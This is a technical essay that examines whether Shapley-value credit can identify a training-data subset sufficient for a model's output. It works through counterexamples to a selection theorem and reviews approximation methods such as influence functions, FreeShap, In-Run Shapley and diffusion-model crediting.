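A coalition that passes the selection rule holds at least t of the credit, unless one of the lower bounds has failed. But a model trained on that coalition alone might not produce the output. In Shapley's glove market, for example, the owner of the right glove has two thirds of the credit but can't sell anything without a left glove. Li and colleagues infer performance from credit in their Theorem 3.2, which relies on an assumption about the effect of removing players.

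### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers test questions that the base model gets wrong before it has trained on any of the players, so v(∅) = 0. It assumes that there is a number ξ ≥ 0 such that removing any set of players U lowers the full score by at most their summed Shapley values plus ξ:

v(N∖U) ≥ v(N) − (the sum of φᵢ over U) − ξ.

Suppose the selection rule uses t = 1 − α and returns the coalition S. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random orders, a model trained only on S has an expected failure rate of at most α + ξ on these questions. The same result holds for the reasoning steps inside the selected examples, with a separate ξ.

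The proof has four steps:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the lower bounds hold, so the true credit of S is at least t.
2. Let U be all the players outside S. By the assumption, v(S) is at least v(N) minus the sum of φᵢ over U, minus ξ.
3. By efficiency, all n Shapley values sum to v(N) − v(∅). So v(N) minus the sum over U equals v(∅) plus the sum over S, and therefore v(S) ≥ v(∅) + (the sum of φᵢ over S) − ξ.
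4. Since v(∅) = 0 and the credit of S is at least t, v(S) ≥ t − ξ. The failure 1 − v(S) is then at most α + ξ.

Li and colleagues use a v that is always either 0 or 1, so the last step gives a stronger result than the one they state. If ξ is less than t, then v(S) is above 0 and must be 1, so the coalition succeeds. If ξ is t or more, the bound on the failure rate is at least 1 and gives no information.

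The theorem is also conditional on every trained model's calibration being valid. Li and colleagues use this calibration to decide when a model should stop generating candidate answers. None of the four steps uses this condition, because the argument works for any value function.

### What the assumption contains

Step 3 only rewrites the assumption. Since the values in U and the values in S have a fixed total, the statement that removing U costs at most its credit plus ξ is equivalent to

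v(S) ≥ v(∅) + (the sum of φᵢ over S) − ξ.

The theorem assumes that no coalition's score falls short of its credit by more than ξ. The sampling and the bounds establish only how much credit S has, so the conclusion that S suffices on its own depends on this assumption.

The proof also uses no property of Shapley values except their total. The same four steps would work for any other division of v(N) − v(∅), such as an equal share for every player, if it satisfied the same inequality.

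So everything depends on the size of ξ, which Li and colleagues never measure, although they do check experimentally whether the selected data change the model's answer. With v(∅) = 0, the smallest ξ that works is the largest value of

(the sum of φᵢ over S) − v(S)

over all coalitions S. If v is monotone and all-or-nothing, this is the largest credit held by any coalition that fails.

In the four-source example, the failing coalitions with the most credit contain just one of B and C, so ξ is 1/6. In the glove market, which has the same Shapley values, A has 2/3 of the credit but fails alone, so ξ is 2/3. With t = 0.6 and perfect sampling, the rule returns {A} in both cases, although {A} is sufficient only in the four-source example.

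### Five sources, all essential

Suppose a question takes five facts to answer, and each fact is in a different source. Then v(S) is 1 if S contains all five sources and 0 otherwise. When sources are added in random order, v rises from 0 to 1 only when the last of the five is added. Each is equally likely to be last, so each has a Shapley value of 0.2. Any four of them hold 0.8 of the total Shapley value, but v is still 0 for those four alone.

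More sampling makes the selection rule worse here. With t = 0.5, δ = 0.25, the radius of Li and colleagues and estimates equal to the true values, the outcomes are:

| Orders | Radius b | Coalition returned | Does it answer the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.170 | none | – |
| 738 | 0.100 | all five sources | yes |
| 1,312 | 0.075 | four sources | no |
| 6,640 | 0.033 | three sources | no |

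At 738 orders, the rule returns the right coalition only because the bounds are so loose that it has to include every source. As the bounds tighten, the rule drops sources that the answer needs, even though all of the bounds on credit are correct throughout. The theorem gives no guarantee here because the smallest valid ξ is 0.8, which is more than t.

Reasoning steps are a plausible case of this kind, since a step in a derivation often makes little sense without the earlier ones.

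### Diminishing returns

The assumption holds with ξ = 0 if v is *submodular*, meaning that a player never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one contained in it.

To see why, pick a coalition S and any order of all the players. Each member of S joins the players who came before it, some of whom are outsiders. If the outsiders were absent, the member would join a smaller coalition, and by diminishing returns it would add at least as much. Without outsiders, the members' contributions would sum to v(S) − v(∅), because they would build up S from nothing. With outsiders present, the members' contributions therefore sum to at most v(S) − v(∅). This is true in every order, so it is true of the average:

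the sum of φᵢ over S ≤ v(S) − v(∅).

That is the rewritten assumption with ξ = 0. The argument holds even if v isn't monotone, and it extends to the case where v has only approximately diminishing returns. If a player's contribution to a larger coalition never exceeds its contribution to a smaller one by more than ε, each member of S adds at most ε to the error, so a coalition S of k members has v(S) ≥ v(∅) + (its credit) − kε.

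When players reinforce one another, so that each adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it, every inequality in the proof reverses. A coalition's credit is then at least v(S) − v(∅). Game theorists welcome this result because it means no group of players could earn more by leaving than the Shapley value gives them. But finding sufficient data requires a lower limit on performance, and here credit gives only an upper limit. The five essential sources are an example.

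Credit still gives some information when players reinforce each other. A coalition with less credit than the output requires can't be sufficient, and removing a set of players from the full coalition lowers its value by at least their summed credit. So high credit is evidence that data are indispensable, but it isn't evidence that they are sufficient.

### All-or-nothing values

For an all-or-nothing value, a correct lower bound of t on a coalition's credit guarantees that the coalition succeeds exactly when no failing coalition has credit t or more. Even if a failing coalition does have that much credit, the rule may still return one that succeeds. In the four-source example with t = 0.15, B alone has enough credit but fails. With good estimates, however, the rule picks A first and stops, and A succeeds on its own.

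When v is monotone and the full model succeeds, a credit of t or more guarantees success exactly when every set whose removal destroys the answer has more than 1 − t of the credit. This is because if a coalition with credit t or more fails, the players outside it have at most 1 − t, and removing them destroys the answer. Li and colleagues use t = 0.5 in their experiments, so every such set would need more than half the credit for the guarantee to hold.

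Raising t makes the guarantee safer. At t = 1 it is always safe for a monotone v, because the players left out have zero credit and never change the score. But no finite sample can reach t = 1 under the original rule, which subtracts one confidence radius for each member, and getting close can take many samples. With 20 essential sources, t must exceed 0.95 to be safe, and a coalition needs at least 1.6 million sampled orders to pass. At 20 evaluations per order, that is about 32 million evaluations, while evaluating every coalition would take only about a million.

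If an all-or-nothing value had diminishing returns, any coalition that passed the threshold would suffice on its own, but the problem would also be trivial. When we add the members of a sufficient coalition one at a time, one of them raises the score from 0 to 1. With diminishing returns, that member would add at least as much to the empty coalition, so it would be sufficient by itself. Training one model on each player alone would therefore be certain to find a sufficient player in n runs, whereas sampling 256 orders takes up to 256n runs.

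The selection rule would also do worse than this simple search. If v is monotone and each of 100 duplicates of one source suffices alone, each has a Shapley value of 0.01. With perfect estimates and t = 0.5, the rule collects 50 of them. With 256 orders, 100 players and the radius of Li and colleagues, every lower bound would almost certainly be negative, so the rule would report failure.

The theorem is therefore most useful between these extremes, where players interact but no failing coalition has much credit. The four-source example is one such case, with ξ = 1/6.

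### One rare fact and many ordinary examples

With more than 372 players and no negative estimates, the settings used by Li and colleagues can return only one player. It then matters whether a player can have most of the credit and still not be sufficient on its own.

A coalition can pass the threshold without sufficing on its own, even in ordinary cases. Suppose that example A contains a rare fact, and 99 other examples each show the model how to format its answer. The model answers correctly if it trains on A and at least one of the others. When the examples are added in random order, A gets the credit unless it comes first, so its Shapley value is 0.99. A model trained on A alone learns the fact but not the format, so it can't give an acceptable answer.

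With 100 players and 256 orders, A's lower bound would be about 0.76, so the rule would return A with t = 0.5. The smallest valid ξ for this example and the earlier ones is:

| The answer requires | Failing coalition with the most credit | Smallest valid ξ |
|---|---|---|
| A, or both B and C | B (or C) | 0.17 |
| A and one of B and C | A | 0.67 |
| all of five sources | any four | 0.80 |
| A and any one of 99 others | A | 0.99 |

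Sampled orders can reveal some of these failures without extra training. If a coalition scored along the way fails but has a large estimated credit, ξ must be large too. In the five-source example, every order passes through a failing coalition of four sources. In the rare-fact example, the failure shows up only at the coalition {A}, which is scored only when A comes first. This has a 92% chance of happening at least once in 256 orders. The check can show that ξ is too large but never that it is small, because the sample covers only a tiny fraction of all coalitions when n is large. Training on the returned coalition directly tests whether it suffices.

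### Can Shapley values rank two coalitions?

Deciding which of two coalitions is better is easier than finding a sufficient one, but Wang and colleagues prove that even this is impossible in general from Shapley values alone. For any list of Shapley values and any two different coalitions, neither empty nor complete, there is one value function with those Shapley values under which the first coalition scores at least as well as the second, and another under which it scores worse.

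Suppose a test compares two coalitions using only the Shapley values. Its worst-case probability of being right when the first coalition is at least as good, plus its worst-case probability of being right when the second is better, is at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

Their example has three clients who contribute data, and a validation set drawn equally from three sources. In one case, each client has data from a different source. In the other, clients 1 and 2 each have data from the same two sources, and client 3 has data from the third.

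| Coalition | Score in the first world | Score in the second world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 alone | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 alone | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both worlds. Clients 1 and 2 together do as well as clients 1 and 3 in the first world but worse in the second, and we can't tell from the Shapley values which world is real.

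The general proof is less damaging than it looks, because it allows scores to be negative or arbitrarily large. If scores are monotone and lie between 0 and 1, some comparisons become possible. For example, if a coalition holds all the credit, its score equals that of the full set, so no other coalition can score higher. But Shapley values still don't settle every comparison. The four-source example and the glove market both meet these conditions and have the same Shapley values, but the coalition of B and C scores as well as the coalition of A and B only in the four-source example.

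### Where ranking works

Wang and colleagues also identify a class of value functions for which the k players with the highest Shapley values always form the best coalition of size k. In this class, every player i has a fixed weight wᵢ, and the score depends only on the total weight:

v(S) = f(w₀ + the sum of wᵢ over S),

where f never decreases. The proof is simple. If player i has a higher weight than player j, replacing j with i never lowers the score of any coalition. Player i therefore has a Shapley value at least as high, so ranking by Shapley value puts the weights in the right order.

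The class includes the correctness of some simple classifiers on one test point. A kernel method, for example, multiplies each training example's label (+1 or −1) by a weight that depends on the example's similarity to the test point, and predicts the sign of the total.

A correct ranking doesn't show how many players are enough. Suppose A has a weight of 2, B and C have a weight of 1 each, and D has a weight of 0. If success requires a total weight of 2, this is the four-source example, and if it requires 3, it is the glove market. The ranking is optimal in both games, but both have the same Shapley values, so we can't work out the required total from them. The five essential sources can be described the same way, with a weight of 1 each and a required total of 5.

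A mixture of clean and bad data is another favourable case. If there are k clean examples, and replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers the score, the k top-ranked examples form the best coalition of size k. This may explain why Shapley values are good at finding mislabelled examples.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained logistic regressions on datasets with various proportions of the labels flipped. For each coalition size, they compared the top-ranked examples with 50,000 random coalitions. On clean data, the top-ranked examples were slightly better or worse than the average random coalition, and far worse than the best one. When many labels were flipped, the top-ranked examples matched or beat the best random coalition.

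They also tried to predict when the ranking would work. For 200 noisy variants of each dataset, they fitted a function of the weighted-sum form to the coalition scores they had already computed for the Shapley values. The ranking generally chose good coalitions when the fit was close, but results varied widely when it was poor, because the weighted-sum form is sufficient but not necessary for a good ranking.

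### Correctness on a single question

These experiments score coalitions by validation accuracy, which averages over many questions. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) reply in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* that this averaging is a large part of the problem. Two training examples can have the same Shapley value for accuracy even if they help with quite different questions. In one of their datasets, the researchers found two such examples whose Shapley values on individual test points had a correlation of only 0.176.

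They show that summed Shapley values can predict correctness on a single test point under what they call the *consistent player* assumption. It means that a training example may sometimes turn a wrong answer into a right one, or a right answer into a wrong one, but never both. The assumption is weaker than monotonicity because it allows for harmful data, and weaker than the weighted-sum form because it doesn't require the players to have the same ranking in every coalition.

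The argument begins by including each training example in a random subset independently, with probability m/n. Adding a helpful example or removing a harmful one can only raise both the score and the subset's total credit. The score and the credit are therefore positively correlated, so successful subsets have more credit on average than failing ones. If γ is the difference between the two averages, a threshold τ halfway between them separates most successes from failures when the total credit varies little. Tian and colleagues give the error probability as

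δ′ = exp(−γ²/(8V + (4/3)φₘₐₓγ)),

where V is the variance of a random subset's total credit and φₘₐₓ is the largest absolute Shapley value.

The consistent player assumption rarely failed in a test of logistic regressions on the Wind dataset, which used 10,000 marginal contributions for each pair of a training point and a test point. The median violation rate across training points was 0.025%, and the highest was 0.16%. These rates are low partly because most contributions are zero, and a zero can't violate the assumption. With 200 training points, the average Shapley value for one test answer is at most 0.5%, so the median violation rate is about a twentieth of that maximum. The assumption is a good approximation for this dataset and model, but it isn't strictly true.

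The evidence for the formula is weaker. Tian and colleagues give an error probability of 0.0036 for selecting 400 of 2,000 training points (0.0041 in their appendix). They assume the inputs to this calculation instead of measuring them, and those inputs actually give about 0.50. A second example with smaller Shapley values does give a low error probability of about 0.0001. The derivation also has a gap, because it conditions on success or failure, which makes the terms dependent, and then uses Bernstein's inequality, which requires independent terms.

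The more important limit for the selection rule is that the result concerns random subsets, while the rule picks the players with the most credit. In the example with the rare fact, all players are consistent. A random subset of 50 succeeds exactly when it contains A, because it then also contains 49 of the other examples. A credit threshold of 0.5 therefore predicts success perfectly at that size. But the selection rule returns {A}, which fails despite having 0.99 of the credit.

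The threshold τ, which depends on the question and the subset size, also differs from the t that a user chooses. Tian and colleagues consider τ too computationally demanding to estimate for every test point, because each point would need many successful and failing subsets.

They avoid estimating it in their own selection method, NASH. For each test question, NASH adds up the credit of the selected examples and applies a function that rises steeply at first and then flattens, so extra credit counts for little on a question that the selected data already cover well. NASH then adds one example at a time, always choosing the one that most raises the total over all questions. In their main experiments, which included fine-tuning the language models BERT and Llama-2-7B, NASH beat selection by ordinary Shapley ranking at every size. This result supports their diagnosis of what goes wrong with accuracy,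 but the experiments don't test whether a small coalition is sufficient for one particular answer.

### Redundancy and curvature

Even with diminishing returns, the top-ranked players may together score poorly because they may duplicate one another. *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (2026) constructs examples in which the k players with the highest Shapley values achieve only about 1/k of the best score possible with k players.

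For instance, a training set might contain ten copies of each of 11 texts. A coalition's score is the fraction of the texts it includes at least once, with one text weighted very slightly more than the others. Each copy gets a tenth of its text's credit, so the ten top-ranked examples are all copies of the text with the extra weight. Together they score about 0.09, while one copy each of ten different texts would score about 0.91.

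The threshold rule is safer than a fixed k here. The ten copies have only 0.09 of the credit, so a rule with t = 0.5 would go on to collect about 55 examples if the estimates were perfect. Diminishing returns guarantee that these examples score at least 0.5, but six different texts would have been enough.

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, treat selection as a sequence of decisions, in which Shapley ranking is a short-sighted linear approximation to the best sequence. They relate its performance to *curvature*, which measures how much of a player's usefulness disappears when everyone else is present. For a monotone v with diminishing returns, the curvature is

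c = 1 − the smallest ratio, over all players i, of [v(N) − v(N∖{i})] to [v({i}) − v(∅)].

If c = 0, each player adds the same amount to any coalition it joins. If c = 1, at least one player is useful alone but redundant in the full set, like each of the copies above. Chi and colleagues guarantee that the top-ranked k players reach at least (1 − c)² of the best score any k players can reach. The guarantee in *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* is 1 − exp(−(1 − c)²), which is lower. At c = 0.5, the two guarantees are 0.25 and 0.22.

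The earlier inequality between credit and score improves both. Let T be the top-ranked k players and O the best coalition of size k, with v(∅) = 0. The score of T is at least its credit, which is at least the credit of O. By the definition of curvature, each member of O has a Shapley value of at least (1 − c) times the score it gets on its own. With diminishing returns, these individual scores add up to at least v(O). So v(T) ≥ (1 − c)v(O), which means T gets at least half of the best score when c = 0.5.

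None of this helps much when the output is a single right-or-wrong answer. If v is monotone and all-or-nothing and has diminishing returns, the curvature is 0 when exactly one player suffices on its own, which makes the guarantee as strong as possible, and 1 when several do, which makes it vacuous.

### Do real learning problems have diminishing returns?

Even a very simple learner violates them. *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* considers numbers between 0 and 1, labelled by whether they are above 1/2. The learner puts its threshold midway between the highest example below 1/2 and the lowest example above it. If all its training examples are on one side of 1/2, it predicts that side's label for every number and is right half of the time.

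Suppose that the only example is at 0. Adding one just above 1/2 puts the threshold near 1/4 and raises accuracy from 50% to about 75%. If the learner also has an example just below 1/2, adding the same new example puts the threshold near 1/2 and raises accuracy from 50% to almost 100%. The second gain is larger by about 1/4, which is the largest violation of diminishing returns for this learner. The guarantee for approximate diminishing returns weakens by 1/4 for each member, so it is useless for a coalition of four.

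The same paper proves an impossibility result for a different problem, in which the data form k groups and each group counts towards the score only once the selection includes enough of its examples. The required number is hidden and differs between groups. For any r from 2 to about k/5.5, there are problems of this kind in which every method that selects at most k examples, including adaptive ones, achieves in expectation at most 4/r of the best possible score. This is because it takes about r selections to find out whether a group will ever count, so a method can try only about k/r groups, and only about one in r of those will count.

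This argument assumes that a method gets information about a group only by selecting from it. Permutation sampling trains on coalitions of every size, so its runs would reveal many groups starting to affect the output. The result therefore rules out a general guarantee for methods that build a sufficient coalition step by step within a fixed budget, but leaves open whether one can be found with enough training runs.

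Violations are smaller when the players are added to a varied set of data that the model already has, called a *core*. For the threshold learner with a core of m random examples, the expected size of the largest violation is at most 4/m. With 1,000 examples, this bound is 0.004, or 0.08 for a coalition of 20. In the paper's samples for a logistic regression and for a small neural network that distinguished handwritten 3s from 5s, the largest violation also shrank as the core grew. Sampling can miss the worst violations, so these results show a trend but don't establish a limit on their size.

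With an all-or-nothing value, every contribution is a whole number, so violations can't be small, and a core helps only if it removes them entirely. In the example with the rare fact, a core that includes one of the formatting examples would do this, because A then turns failure into success by itself, has all of the credit and is sufficient. But A is sufficient only together with the core, so this doesn't show whether a model trained on A alone would give the answer.

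## What does it cost to value a data subset, and what do shortcuts do to the guarantee?

With 100 players, 256 random orders pass through up to 25,600 coalitions, and scoring each coalition requires a trained model. Coalitions contain half of the data on average, so if training time is proportional to the amount of data, training a model for each one takes as long as about 12,900 full training runs. Reusing the model when a coalition repeats avoids training only about 600 of the 25,600 models.

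One test in *SurrogateSHAP* has 100 players, which are the brands in a set of fashion photographs. Fine-tuning an image model on one coalition and scoring the images it generates takes 105 minutes. At that rate, 25,600 coalitions would take more than five years.

This computation assigns credit for one output. The same models can be scored on other questions, but only if they are saved. The smallest model that Li and colleagues tested has 3 billion parameters, so at two bytes per parameter, 25,600 copies would take up about 154 terabytes.

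Treating single examples as players takes far more computation. With 35,000 examples, 256 orders require training nine million models, and each epoch of training them takes about 157 billion passes over an example. Li and colleagues also define v using stopping thresholds calibrated separately for each trained model, on 1,500 questions with up to 16 candidate answers each. This calibration requires up to 24,000 generated answers per coalition, but their formula for the total computation counts it only once.

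Truncating the orders reduces the number of models. The shortcuts below make each model cheaper or do without it.

### Updating a model instead of retraining it

Influence functions start from a trained model. For each training example, they take the gradient of the loss and multiply it by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The result estimates how the parameters would change if that example counted slightly more. In the simplest version, adding up these changes for all members of a coalition gives the coalition's estimated parameters.

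Li and colleagues apply such updates only to the language-model head, the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into word probabilities. After they compute the gradients once, the training compute for an order grows with n instead of n². But the estimate is designed for small changes, and two coalitions in the same order can differ by almost the whole dataset. The estimate also omits any changes that fine-tuning would make to earlier layers. Li and colleagues show that their updates run much faster than fine-tuning, but they don't compare the resulting values with those from fine-tuning, so the size of the error is unknown.

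Evidence from other models is mixed. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) checked three influence methods by retraining small GPT-2-type language models on controlled splits of the data. The examples these methods ranked as influential were relevant on average but didn't always have the property under study, and the results varied between grammar and factual knowledge.

*SurrogateSHAP* includes a harsher test, based on the *linear datamodeling score*. The test trains models on 100 random coalitions, adds up the credit of each coalition's members, and computes the rank correlation between these totals and the models' actual scores. A perfect ranking gets 100%. Two influence methods got between −6% and 24% on three image datasets. Part of the problem is that they approximate leave-one-out, and real leave-one-out retraining also scored around zero on two of the three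 datasets.

Other methods also avoid a full training run. *Losing is for Cherishing* (2025) uses machine unlearning, which removes the effect of some data from a trained model. *Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) limits each training run to a few epochs, at an adjusted learning rate, and uses the score at that point. It also trains a separate network to predict the Shapley values for any new test input without further training.

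### Replacing fine-tuning with a kernel

FreeShap, from Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, replaces fine-tuning with kernel regression, which predicts a label from the labels of similar examples. Two examples count as similar if they would push the pretrained model's parameters in similar directions, as measured by the inner product of their gradients. If K holds these similarities, X_S the inputs in coalition S and Y_S their labels, the prediction for a test input x is

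f_S(x) = K(x, X_S) K(X_S, X_S)⁻¹ Y_S.

The large matrix K has to be computed only once. Scoring a coalition then takes some linear algebra on the rows and columns that belong to its members, but no training.

FreeShap is the shortcut that has been compared most directly with real fine-tuning. On four text-classification datasets, Wang, Lin and colleagues sampled 500 training examples, estimated Shapley values by fine-tuning the language model BERT, and compared the values of 50 examples with FreeShap's. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.84, compared with 0.28 to 0.68 for an older shortcut that trains for a single epoch.

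These are respectable numbers for ranking examples, and the true agreement may be better, since the reference values also contain sampling error. They are much less useful for a threshold rule, because doubling every value would change the sum without changing the correlation. The experiment also used accuracy over a test set instead of a single answer. Tian and colleagues still relied on FreeShap in 2026, with 200 to 1,000 orders, for their fine-tuning experiments. FreeShap covers only classification, and its inventors call extending it to generated text non-trivial.

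### Adding up credit during one training run

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* gets rid of coalitions altogether. Training consists of many small steps, each using a batch of examples. At every step, the method considers how much the loss on a chosen test text would have changed if only part of the batch had been used. Because the steps are small, this change is nearly a sum of separate contributions, and an example's Shapley value for the step is approximately

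learning rate × (gradient on the example · gradient on the test text).

Adding these up over all steps gives the example's *In-Run* value. A second-order version includes a term for how examples in the same batch interact. The simple version takes almost no longer than ordinary training, and the second-order version needs one more backward pass per step.

The paper tests this on GPT-2 small, trained on a large text collection called the Pile. About 16% of the training texts had negative second-order values. When retrained without those texts, the model reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps, so the values did identify data that slowed training.

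In-Run values don't show whether a coalition S is sufficient, though. Each step starts from the parameters that training on the *full* dataset has produced so far, so the method doesn't estimate where a model trained only on S from the start would end up. In the earlier example with one rare fact and 99 examples of formatting, the model would already have learned the format before most steps, so a high In-Run value for the rare fact wouldn't show that it is enough alone.

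The In-Run method also doesn't sample orders, so its values have no radius b. Their error comes from treating each training step as nearly linear. The method needs either the test text before training or saved checkpoints. Its fast computation works for plain stochastic gradient descent but not directly for Adam, a more popular optimiser.

### Crediting the contributors to image models

Valuing contributors instead of single images reduces the number of players. In *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024) treat 20 image classes, 50 celebrities and 258 artists as players in three separate tests. They remove the smallest weights from the fully trained model, fine-tune the smaller model on all the data to restore its quality, and then fine-tune it briefly on each coalition. Scoring a coalition takes 10 to 23 minutes, 5 to 19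 times faster than retraining. The linear datamodeling scores were 61%, 26% and 61%, compared with 31%, 22% and 25% for the best alternative on each dataset.

*SurrogateSHAP* also skips the fine-tuning. To score a coalition of artists, it uses the full model to generate pictures in the style of those artists only, and rates the result. This assumes that a model trained on the coalition alone would draw each artist's style much as the full model does. The paper compares both shortcuts with real training on 100 coalitions. The errors below are root-mean-square errors as a fraction of the range of scores. The row for a different seed gives the difference between two real training runs on the same data.

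| | 20 image classes | 258 artists | 100 brands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per coalition: real training | 234 | 129 | 105 |
| Minutes: pruned and fine-tuned | 27 | 14 | 54 |
| Minutes: *SurrogateSHAP* | 11 | 11 | 35 |
| Error: real training, different seed | 0.053 | 0.082 | 0.116 |
| Error: pruned and fine-tuned | 0.150 | 0.166 | 0.296 |
| Error: *SurrogateSHAP* | 0.071 | 0.124 | 0.265 |

On the image classes, the training-free score's error is only slightly larger than the difference between two training runs with different seeds. On the brands, it is more than twice that difference.

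*SurrogateSHAP*'s linear datamodeling scores were between 32% and 80%. The pruning method scored lower in that paper than in its own, with 40% for one measure of image quality on the 20 classes and −14% for another. The two papers' results don't contradict each other, because the models and some of the measures were different, but they suggest that a shortcut's accuracy in one setting is a poor predictor of its accuracy in another.

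Neither method suits the search for a sufficient coalition. Both start from a model trained on everyone's data, so they can make a small coalition look more capable than it is. *SurrogateSHAP* also bounds its error by the drift in each artist's pictures multiplied by the largest rate at which the score can change, but an all-or-nothing score jumps, so it has no such rate. The method fits decision trees to the sampled scores and computes the exact Shapley values of the trees, so it produces no independent contributions from which to calculate b.

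### Fewer players

Another way to reduce the computation is to have fewer players. *Local Shapley* (2026) considers only the training points relevant to the given prediction. This is safe if the other points can't affect that prediction, which is hard to guarantee for a neural network. Li and colleagues, among others, reduce the number of players by grouping examples.

Grouping is especially useful for duplicates. Suppose a training set has 100 examples, of which ten are copies of a text that answers the question and 90 are irrelevant. The first copy in each order gets all the credit, so each copy has a Shapley value of 0.1. With 256 orders and δ = 0.25, the radius of Li and colleagues is 0.229. If the estimates equal the true values, each copy's lower bound is then −0.129. No example has a positive bound, so the selection rule fails, even though any one copy would be enough. The one-sided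 radius for a monotone value, 0.108, is also too large.

Sampling more orders solves the problem, but slowly. With t = 0.5, the rule of Li and colleagues is first met at about 5,350 orders, when the radius falls to 0.05, and it then returns all ten copies. Merging the copies into one player gives that player a value of 1, so 53 orders are enough.

Near-duplicates behave in almost the same way, as long as someone identifies them before sampling starts. The simple version of In-Run gives each copy full credit, however many copies there are, while the second-order version divides the credit among similar examples.

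As the merger of B and C showed, a merged player's value isn't always the sum of its members' values. Suppose we replace one of the 90 irrelevant examples with an independent text, E, that also answers the question. The ten copies and E have a value of 1/11 each, so the copies have 10/11 in total. If we merge the copies into one player, that player and E have a value of 1/2 each. At t = 0.5 and 256 orders, the rule returns both, although either is enough.

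To value an example, Sun and colleagues keep the members of its group as separate players and merge each of the other groups into a single player. With 10,000 examples in 100 groups of 100, this leaves 199 players. They say this greatly reduces computation, which is true compared with scoring every possible coalition. But permutation sampling needs more evaluations, because valuing all the examples takes a separate game for each group. One order in each of the 100 games takes 19,900 evaluations, compared with 10,000 for one order of all the examples.

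The values no longer add up to the full total either. If B and C form a group in the four-source example, they count as one player against A, so A gets 1/2. B and C then get 1/6 each in their own game, which brings the total to 5/6 instead of 1. Sun and colleagues correct such gaps by spreading the difference equally over all players, which would give 1/24 to D, a source that never helps.

The hierarchical method of Xiao and colleagues sorts examples into a tree of clusters. It samples orders of the clusters at each level, then passes a cluster's credit down to its parts in proportion to how well each part scores alone. With an all-or-nothing score, this can break down. If B and C form a cluster, both score 0 alone, and the proportions are 0/0. (The method also adds a bonus for separating examples with different labels, which might avoid this in a classification task.)

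Xiao and colleagues prove that the total credit is off by no more than the sum of the sampling errors at each level, plus any error from splitting credit equally inside large clusters. They also prove that if no example's value is off by more than ε, choosing the top k examples loses at most 2kε of credit. Both results compare the method with a version of itself that has no sampling error, so neither limits how far its values can be from the ordinary Shapley values.

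In their experiments, they trained models on the 30% of examples with the highest values. The hierarchical values gave better models than ordinary Monte Carlo values on all four datasets. On pictures of clothing, for example, accuracy was 89.1% instead of 87.9%. The hierarchical values were also 3.6 to 5.4 times faster to compute, which is useful but far below the factors of 14 and 100 they claim. In another test, which divides a payment among five sellers, the method's reported shares add up to 1.10 instead of 1, so its apparent fairness there deserves little weight.

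### What is left of the guarantee

The confidence bound still holds if a shortcut samples independent orders, as FreeShap and the influence updates of Li and colleagues do, but it applies only to the Shapley values of the approximate scores. If every approximate score is within η of the true score, each of these Shapley values is within 2η of the true Shapley value.

Lin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their pruned models, where the vector of errors in all n values has length at most 2√n times the largest error in a score. To keep the guarantee, one would subtract b + 2η from each estimate instead of b. Even η = 0.1 would mean subtracting another 0.2 for every selected player.

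For all-or-nothing scores, a single wrongly scored coalition makes η equal to 1 and the 2η bound useless, but it moves any Shapley value by at most 1/n. A coalition affects a player's contribution only if it is the coalition just before or just after that player arrives, which happens in at most 1/n of the possible orders. More generally, the error in a player's value is at most the share of orders in which the shortcut wrongly scores the coalition just before the player arrives, plus the share in which it wrongly scores the one just after. If both shares are 5%, the error is at most 0.1. Researchers could estimate these shares by actually training models on a random sample of such coalitions, but none of the studies above does this for all-or-nothing scores.

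A shortcut can estimate Shapley values with little error and still be seriously wrong about which subset is sufficient. In the rare-fact example, suppose the shortcut starts from a model that can already produce the format. It may evaluate every coalition correctly except the one containing only the rare fact, which it wrongly counts as a success. This error raises the fact's value only from 0.99 to 1.00, but the selection rule then returns that coalition, which is not sufficient.

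Splitting the sample restores the guarantee on credit with a modest amount of real training. The shortcut selects the coalition from the first batch of orders. The second batch requires real training, but only just before and just after each chosen player arrives. For the rare fact, with t = 0.5 and δ = 0.25, 20 fresh orders give a one-sided radius of 0.37, even without assuming that v is monotone. The lower bound would be about 0.62, and it takes at most 40 training runs instead of 25,600. Checking whether the chosen example is enough takes one more run, on that example alone, and in this case the model would fail.

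### Random training and random data

The scores in the table above differ between seeds by 5% to 12% of the range of scores, and this variation is noise in v itself. The bounds therefore cover the Shapley values of the average score across seeds. For an all-or-nothing score, that average is the probability of success.

A success probability below 1 can leave the selection rule too little margin for estimation error. If training on all the data gives the right answer 60% of the time and the base model never does, the total credit is only 0.6. Even if one player has all of it, the radius must be at most 0.1 for that player to pass the threshold t = 0.5. Under Li and colleagues' formula for the radius, this takes 1,337 orders with 100 players and δ = 0.25, compared with 54 if the model trained on all the data were always right.

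It is tempting to train several models per coalition and average their scores. For estimating Shapley values, this wastes training runs. Let σ² be the variance of a player's average contribution between orders, and τ² the variance that random training adds within an order. With r runs per coalition and a total of T runs, there is enough for T/(nr) orders, and the variance of the estimate is

n(rσ² + τ²)/T.

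This is smallest at r = 1, so it is better to use the runs on new orders. Averaging also leaves fewer orders for the confidence bound, so going from one run to four on the same budget doubles b.

Training with several seeds is more useful at the end, for testing the coalition that the rule returns. If ten models trained on that coalition with different seeds all give the right answer, we can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is at least 74%.

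*Data Shapley in One Training Run* raises the more basic objection that values based on retraining describe what the data contribute to a training *procedure* on average, so two models from the same procedure get the same values even if they behave differently. This may not satisfy someone who wants to know why one particular model gave an answer. In-Run values are specific to one model, but as explained above, they don't show what a coalition could do by itself.

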